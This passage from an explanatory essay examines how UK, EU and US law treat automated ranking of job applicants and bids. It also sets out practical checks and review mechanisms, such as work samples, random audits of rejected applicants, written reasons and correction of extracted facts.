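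This is close to the gap that worried Lin. The reasoning fits the applicant in 200th place well, because her application went unopened solely on account of her rank. But SCHUFA ran its scoring as its own business, whereas a recruitment vendor often handles data on the employer's behalf, so the employer might be responsible for both the ranking and the rejection.

The rules on automated decisions in the UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 depend on whether there was "meaningful human involvement" in taking the decision. The Information Commissioner's Office would probably say there was none for the 270 unread applicants, as it did for the red candidates in its own example. The employer would not necessarily have broken the law, because the Act allows most decisions made without such involvement, with tighter limits where they use sensitive data such as health records. But the employer must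 tell applicants about these decisions and let them respond, contest the result and ask for a person to intervene.

The EU's AI Act regulates the system and the people who run it more than the individual decision. It classes software that filters or evaluates job applicants as high-risk. The vendor must design the software so that people can understand its limits, override it and stay alert to automation bias. The employer must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. An amendment has postponed these duties for recruitment software from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027.

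A well-trained recruiter with full authority to override the ranking might satisfy the AI Act and still leave 270 applications unopened, since none of these laws sets a minimum reading time. Reading the applications at a minute each would take her four and a half hours.

Under American discrimination law, by contrast, Mobley's case depends on whether the software took part in the decision, regardless of whether a person did too. Even if the recruiter read all 300 applications, the vendor might still be liable if a biased rating had put older applicants at a disadvantage.

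The cleaning firm could not use most of these rules. Article 22 protects only individuals, and the AI Act's list of high-risk uses does not include scoring bids. The firm also needs these rules less, because it can challenge an unreasonable score whether a person or a program produced it.

### Checks on the people who are chosen

Employers and buyers can check an application or bid against something AI did not write. An employer might ask a finalist to do part of the job while somebody watches. This shows more about the finalist's ability than a take-home task, which a chatbot could complete, and it lets people without a track record prove themselves. If it takes more than an hour or two, the employer should pay for it, or people who can't afford unpaid work will drop out.

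A buyer can ask the people who would run the contract to give a live presentation. AI may have written their slides, but they would still have to explain what they would do if three cleaners were ill on the first day of term. Presentations favour confident speakers, so the questions should be about the work.

A site visit can confirm that a firm has the staff and equipment it described, though the firm may prepare for the visit. References are easier to arrange but also easier to manipulate. A phone call to a former customer is better than a letter, which AI could have written, and the buyer will learn more from a customer the bidder did not suggest.

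All of these checks take time, so buyers and employers mostly reserve them for finalists. They can show that a finalist is worse than the paperwork suggested, but they can't help a good applicant whom the software ranked 200th. An employer could estimate how often the software rejects good applicants by also giving the work sample to a few rejected applicants chosen at random. If it invited five for each of 20 similar vacancies and 15 of the 100 did well, it could estimate that about 15% of rejected applicants were good enough, give or take seven percentage points. It could then compare the pass rates of older and younger people, although it would need a larger sample to detect a small difference.

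### Reasons and review for the people who are not

With written reasons, a losing bidder can check the evaluation against its own bid and take any mistake to someone with the power to correct it. A zero for training is easy to dispute, but a paragraph about "limited evidence of a strategic approach to workforce development" is much harder, and AI can produce such paragraphs for any score. Evaluators should therefore record their reasons, with page references, before they know who has won.

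A review body can make the buyer score the bids again, which gives evaluators a reason to keep good notes. But it acts only when a bidder complains in time, and it does not usually choose the winner. In the US, the Government Accountability Office (GAO) checks whether the evaluation was reasonable and followed the announced criteria. If AI had written a plausible justification for each score, GAO might find nothing wrong with an evaluation that no official had carried out, just as a court might accept AI-written answers to public comments.

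Employers could show each applicant the facts that the software took from her application before anyone uses them to rank her, even though they could not hold a hearing for everyone they reject and few applicants would want one. The applicant with the unusual CV would see "relevant experience: 0 years" and correct it in a minute. She is the best person to check that entry, just as the parties to a dispute are the best people to check the American Arbitration Association's AI summary of it. Some applicants would exaggerate, so the employer would have to verify the corrections of anyone it wanted to hire. It would also need to rank applicants on the corrected facts and have a person read any applications that the software still could not interpret.
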